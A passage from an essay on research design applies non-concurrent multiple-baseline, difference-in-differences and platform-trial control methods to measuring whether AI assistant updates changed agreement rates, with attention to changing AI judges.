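Something else that happened on 11 March could have caused the rise in the chat app that day. Explaining all three rises this way would require a suitable event on each of 11 March, 11 June and 11 September. Slocum and colleagues base their case on this argument, and they require the series to differ in three respects so that the argument also applies to explanations other than outside events.

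| Threat | What it depends on | What must differ between series |
|---|---|---|
| Maturation | Time elapsed | Number of days in the baseline |
| Testing | Practice with the test | Number of sessions in the baseline |
| Coinciding change | The calendar | Date on which the treatment begins |

The baselines for the three products above all last ten days and differ only in their dates. Their equal length hardly matters if the model is fixed and every session starts fresh. Smith, Kronfli and Vollmer (2022), in *Commentary on Slocum et al. (2022)*, defend baselines of equal length for some studies of people. Their example is an experiment that taught 24 participants to draw publication-quality graphs in Excel, which people are unlikely to learn without training. Slocum and colleagues would call such a study a quasi-multiple baseline, and would expect the researcher to argue that equal baselines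 did no harm. That argument would fail for accounts with memory switched on, because ten days of saved notes could produce a jump on the eleventh day in all three products.

Smith and colleagues also reproduce a table from Christ's *Experimental control and threats to internal validity* (2007) that quantifies the argument about dates. Six measurements in each series leave five gaps in which an outside change could occur. If one such change occurs at random in each series, the chance that it coincides with the treatment date every time is 1/5² = 0.04 for two series and 1/5³ = 0.008 for three. Like the earlier calculation for a double coincidence, this assumes that the events are independent.

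### The dispute over concurrent measurement

Most textbooks rate non-concurrent designs below concurrent ones, and one that Slocum and colleagues quote calls them "inherently weaker". The reason is that only concurrent series let an observer compare systems on the same day. If agreement jumps in the chat app on 11 March but stays flat in the coding assistant, which was probed the same day, the flat series seems to show that nothing else happened that day. An observer who did not start probing the coding assistant until June cannot make that comparison.

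Slocum and colleagues answer that the flat series is weak evidence, because an outside event will appear in it only if the event reaches both series and affects both in a similar way. An illness may reach only one participant. Peanut butter sandwiches at lunch reach every resident of a group home, but may disrupt the behaviour only of those with a mild allergy. Kazdin and Kopel noted in 1975 that the comparison requires a treatment to affect only its own series and outside events to affect all of them, and that neither is guaranteed. Since nobody can count the events that a flat series misses, Slocum and colleagues rely instead on repetition at well-separated dates. Concurrent and non-concurrent designs both offer this, so they conclude that a non-concurrent study can be just as strong.

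Their objection has some force for assistants. If the provider loosens a safety classifier in the chat app alone, the coding assistant's scores will stay flat and the observer will be wrongly reassured. But some events do affect every series, and many of them come from the observer's own setup. A new judge, a bug in the scoring code or an edited probe set changes the scores of every product measured that day.

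The journal published five commentaries, and four accepted that non-concurrent designs can be rigorous. Two of those four still preferred concurrent designs. Horner and Machalicek (2022), in *Honoring Uncontrolled Events*, expect researchers to find that concurrent designs give more control over threats, and Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Examining and Enhancing the Methodological Quality of Nonconcurrent Multiple-Baseline Designs*, think the concurrent design "should generally be the design of choice". Smith and colleagues agree with Slocum in most cases but not all. For example, if the series are several settings in one person's life, recovery from an illness could improve behaviour in every setting, and concurrent measurement would help to reveal this. They also advise caution because version 4.1 of the What Works Clearinghouse handbook, from 2020, accepts only concurrent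 series.

Kennedy, the fifth commentator, rejected the argument. He thought non-concurrent designs do not control for many outside events and may not control for changes in measurement, such as human observers gradually changing how they code what they see.

Slocum, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting an Analysis of Threats to Internal Validity in Multiple Baseline Designs*, reply that the same three differences also guard against observer drift. Drift that depends on elapsed time, the number of sessions or a particular date cannot produce a jump at the right moment in three series that differ in all of these. They also argue that the concurrent version has drawbacks. A flat series can make researchers overconfident. Keeping every series running also tends to shorten the gaps between start dates, because researchers are reluctant to hold a patient in baseline for months, and with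 gaps of one to three days a single event could affect two series. Finally, series that are alike enough to register the same outside events are also more exposed to an event that affects them all, and then only the gap between start dates protects the study. If that gap is long enough to protect it, repetition alone is sufficient.

This works well for showing whether an effect exists, but less well for showing how large it is. The debate hardly touches on size, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether an update did serious harm. An untreated series measured on the same dates can show how much of a rise had other causes, and the observer can subtract that amount.

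### A fixed snapshot beside the assistant

Suppose that in the original ABA study the observer also sends the 200 probes every day to a fixed snapshot of an older model, and that one judge, an AI model behind an alias, scores both sets of answers. On day 11 the provider updates both the judge and the assistant, and on day 21 it rolls both back.

| Series | A1 | B | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public assistant | 12% | 21% | 12% |
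| Fixed snapshot | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| Difference | 0 | 6 points | 0 |

The snapshot did not change, so its rise of 3 points must come from something else, and the new judge is the obvious suspect. Subtracting it gives

(21 − 12) − (15 − 12) = 6 points.

Economists call this calculation *difference-in-differences*. Without the snapshot, the observer would have reported 9 points. The return phase would not have revealed the mistake, because the judge and the assistant both reverted to their old versions.

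The observer must assume that, without the update, both series would have moved by the same amount. Even in this simple case, that is only roughly true. If the new judge's only fault is that it counts some non-agreeing answers as agreeing, it has fewer answers to mislabel once the assistant agrees more often. A false-alarm rate of 3.4% would raise the snapshot's measured rate from 12% to 15%, and the assistant's from a true rate of 18.2% to 21%. The real effect would then be 6.2 points instead of 6. The error grows when the two series start far apart. A snapshot that agreed with 40% of the statements would have risen by only 2 points, so the observer would have subtracted too little.

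Subtraction can also remove part of the update's effect. Suppose the judge never changed, and the update included a looser classifier that the provider applied to every model it serves. The snapshot would again rise by 3 points, but that rise would be part of the update's effect, so it should not be subtracted and the right answer would be 9 points. Kazdin and Kopel's worry about treatments that spread between series applies here. A second comparison series can separate the two cases. An open model running on the observer's own computer goes through the judge but not through the provider's classifiers. If the open model's rate rises with the snapshot's, the judge caused the rise. If the open model stays at 12% while the snapshot rises, the change is on the provider's side, and the observer has to find out whether that change came with the update.

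Subtracting the extra series makes the estimate less precise. With the daily standard deviation of 3 points assumed earlier, the comparison of the update phase with the two baselines has a margin of error of 2.3 points for one series and 3.2 points for the difference between two independent series. The loss of precision is smaller if both series rise and fall together from day to day, because subtraction removes the movements they share.

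### Three staggered releases and a changed judge

If an observer has no comparison series, three non-concurrent series may expose the same error, depending on how often the judge changes. Suppose the update has no effect on any of the three products, and a change of judge raises scores by 3 points.

| What happens to the judge | Chat app, March | Coding assistant, June | Office assistant, September |
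|---|---|---|---|
| Changes once, on 11 March | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes at every release | +3 | +3 | +3 |

In the first case, the new judge scores all of the June and September windows, including their baselines, so it creates no jump in either. The effect does not repeat, which gives the observer good reason to doubt the March result. Slocum and colleagues describe this protection, but it works less well when the update has a real effect. If the true effect were 6 points in every product, the three results would be 9, 6 and 6, and most people would attribute the difference to the products.

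In the second case, where the judge changes with every release, repetition makes a false result more convincing. The judge can easily change this way if an observer always uses the newest model as the judge or lets each assistant score its own answers.

Horner and Machalicek put a similar case to Slocum and colleagues, in which three teachers share one copy of an enjoyable social studies programme. It happens to reach each classroom on the day that researchers introduce their own treatment there, in October, November and January. Slocum and colleagues reply that this takes three perfectly timed coincidences, which no three-series design can withstand, and that measuring all the classrooms throughout would not have helped. They are right about the classrooms, but a judge that changes with every release requires no coincidence, because the release itself, or the observer's own routine, brings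 in the new judge. Slocum and colleagues insist that no single outside event should be able to explain several series, and they rely mainly on the time between start dates to ensure this. However, a gap of three months cannot rule out a cause that returns with each release.

Concurrent measurement would help if one judge scored all the products, because the coding and office assistants' scores would both rise by 3 points on 11 March, months before their own updates. If each assistant judged itself, the other two assistants' scores would stay flat and the error would go undetected, as it did in the classrooms. Saving all the answers and scoring them together at the end removes the problem in either design.

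### What separate windows gain and lose

Non-concurrent series let the observer use existing records, including scores that someone else collected before anyone suspected an update. The series can also come from products that differ in many ways. Smith and colleagues point out that near-identical series make comparisons more sensitive but leave open whether the effect would appear anywhere else. An effect that recurs in a chat app, a coding assistant and an office assistant, months apart, is more likely to appear in a fourth product than one seen three times in the same app. Keeping the series far apart can also prevent a single disturbance from affecting them all. Researchers who reward animals with food keep them hungry for similar reasons, instead of letting hunger vary and checking afterwards whether it mattered.

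Cases can go missing from archives, a problem that concurrent studies largely avoid. Christ thought non-concurrent designs might be more prone to this. With assistants, people are more likely to keep and publish a record if it shows a jump. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will flag, on average, three out of 60 updates that didn't change behaviour, and anyone who saw only those three would seem to have an effect replicated at three separate dates. To guard against this, the observer should list the series before looking at the results and report them all.

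Kratochwill, Levin and colleagues want non-concurrent studies to include more replication and randomisation. Levin explains two forms of randomisation that suit multiple baselines: drawing the order in which the cases receive the treatment, and drawing each case's start date. Suppose the provider draws a release date for each of three products from five possible days. There are 5³ = 125 possible schedules, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.008. Drawing the order of the products as well gives six times as many schedules, 750, and lowers the smallest p-value to about 0.001. But the observer can use the extra schedules only with concurrent data, because calculating the effect as if the chat app had come last, for example, requires the chat app's scores from September.

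Providers that release updates region by region could randomise the order and timing with little extra effort. *Designs for Evaluating the Community-Level Impact of Comprehensive Prevention Programs* describes a youth violence prevention project in Richmond that treated each of three communities as a separate series and randomised both the order and the timing in which they received the programme. Local partners supported the plan, particularly because every community would eventually receive the programme. A company could do the same with three countries. It would learn more than it does by starting wherever is most convenient, and every country would still eventually get the update.

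### Measuring an old baseline again

Unlike a person, a model can sometimes be tested again in an earlier state. If the provider still offers the old snapshot, an observer can probe it alongside the new version and use the same judge for both. This turns a non-concurrent comparison into a concurrent one.

Suppose an observer recorded a rate of 12% for the old model in February and measures 21% for the new one in December. Fresh answers from the old snapshot, scored in December, give 15%. The difference between the versions is therefore 6 points, and the other 3 come from whatever else changed over those ten months. If the observer also saved February's answers, today's judge can score them too. Say it gives them 14%. The gap of 9 points then has three parts:

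(14 − 12) + (15 − 14) + (21 − 15) = 2 + 1 + 6.

The new judge accounts for 2 points and the difference between the versions for 6. The remaining point reflects a change in how the old snapshot answers. New classifiers or serving software may have caused it, though with 2,000 answers on each side it could easily be noise.

The new version must also be available today. A provider that withdrew an update may never offer that version as a snapshot, so the observer may have only the answers collected while it was live. Comparing those old scores with a newly measured baseline would reintroduce the difference in timing that the exercise is meant to remove. The same judge would at least have to score both sets of answers, and even then any change in the serving system could affect the comparison.

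Even a perfect repeat in December covers less of the system than the February test did, because the model snapshot does not include February's system prompt, router, saved notes or search results. The repeat tests February's weights under December's classifiers. It also assumes that the chatbot was using the same model as the snapshot, and providers generally do not disclose whether it was.

### Old control groups in clinical trials

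Statisticians have studied the bias from old baselines most closely in *platform trials*, which are clinical trials that test several treatments against one shared control group and can add new treatments after they start. Control patients who enrolled before a treatment joined are its *non-concurrent controls*. Including them makes the control group larger, and according to *Developing generic templates to shape the future*, the potential gain in statistical power is greatest for treatments that join latest. But including them can also bias the comparison, because patients, standard care or methods of assessment may have changed in the meantime.

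Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, simulated a trial with two periods. Treatment 1 and the control group had 125 patients each in both periods, and treatment 2 joined in the second period with 250. In one scenario, the control group's average outcome improved by 0.1 standard deviations between the periods and treatment 2 did nothing. If researchers pool all the controls, half of them come from the earlier, worse period, so the control average is 0.05 too low and treatment 2 looks 0.05 better than it is. On these figures a test designed to give false positives 2.5% of the time would give them about 8% of the time. In general,

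bias = share of old controls × change in the control outcome since then,

and the direction follows the trend. When outcomes are improving, pooling flatters the new treatment. When they are getting worse, it hides real benefits. The same holds for an assistant's scores. If a new judge raises every score by 3 points, a comparison with the old baseline alone overstates the rise by 3 points, and a comparison with an equal mixture of old and fresh baseline answers overstates it by 1.5.

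Bofill Roig and colleagues studied a correction that uses treatment 1, which ran in both periods. It estimates the current control outcome as

(1 − w) × current controls + w × (old controls + change in treatment 1).

The last bracket is a difference-in-differences in which treatment 1 replaces the fixed snapshot used earlier. The weight *w* depends on the group sizes. In this trial it was one quarter, which reduced the variance of the control estimate by 25%. When the time trend was the same in every group, the correction removed the bias regardless of the trend's shape.

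The bias came back when the trends differed. If treatment 1's outcomes rose by less than the control group's, the false-positive rate could exceed 5%, twice the intended level. If they rose by more, the rate could fall below 1%, and the trial was less likely to detect an effective treatment. For yes-or-no outcomes, the rate exceeded 10% in one scenario, in which treatment 1 was harmful.

A further difficulty with yes-or-no outcomes also affects agreement rates. The standard model for these outcomes assumes that a trend multiplies the odds by the same factor in every group, rather than adding the same number of percentage points. In the snapshot example, a rise from 12% to 15% multiplies the odds by 1.29. Dividing the assistant's odds at 21% by that factor gives a corrected rate of 17.0%, an effect of 5.0 points. Subtracting percentage points gave 6, and assuming a judge with a fixed false-alarm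 rate gave 6.2. All three estimates indicate that the update had an effect, but reporting "6 points" without stating the assumption would overstate the precision.

Pooling the old and new controls when a test finds no difference between them can still produce too many false positives, depending on how strict the test is. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues, 2023) reports this finding from a review of 43 articles on statistical methods. This happens because such tests miss modest changes. With 2,000 answers on each side, a test at the 5% level would miss a shift in the judge from 12% to 13.5% about seven times in ten.

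The same review covered 37 guidelines from medical regulators, most of them about control data from outside the trial. Thirty warned that the groups might not be comparable. Some discouraged old controls where assessment methods might have changed, as with functional tests in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. A change of judge creates the same problem when scoring an AI assistant. Regulators were more open to old controls for rare diseases, where patients are scarce, and some guidelines also mentioned cases where a large effect is expected. Bofill Roig and colleagues consider earlier patients from the same trial safer than patients from outside it, because the trial can use one measurement procedure throughout and record any change in care. By the same reasoning, an observer's own scores from February are a better baseline than a figure from someone else's paper.

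Doctors use control patients from earlier trials because new patients are hard to find. Fresh answers from a snapshot are easy to collect, so an observer who can still reach the old model has no good reason to pool them with old scores. The trial methods become useful once the provider has retired the snapshot. The observer can then measure how much the scores of other snapshots that are still available have changed over the same months, with the same probes and judges. If none has changed by more than 3 points, a gap of 9 between the old scores and the new ones is probably not all measurement error, while a gap of 2 could be.
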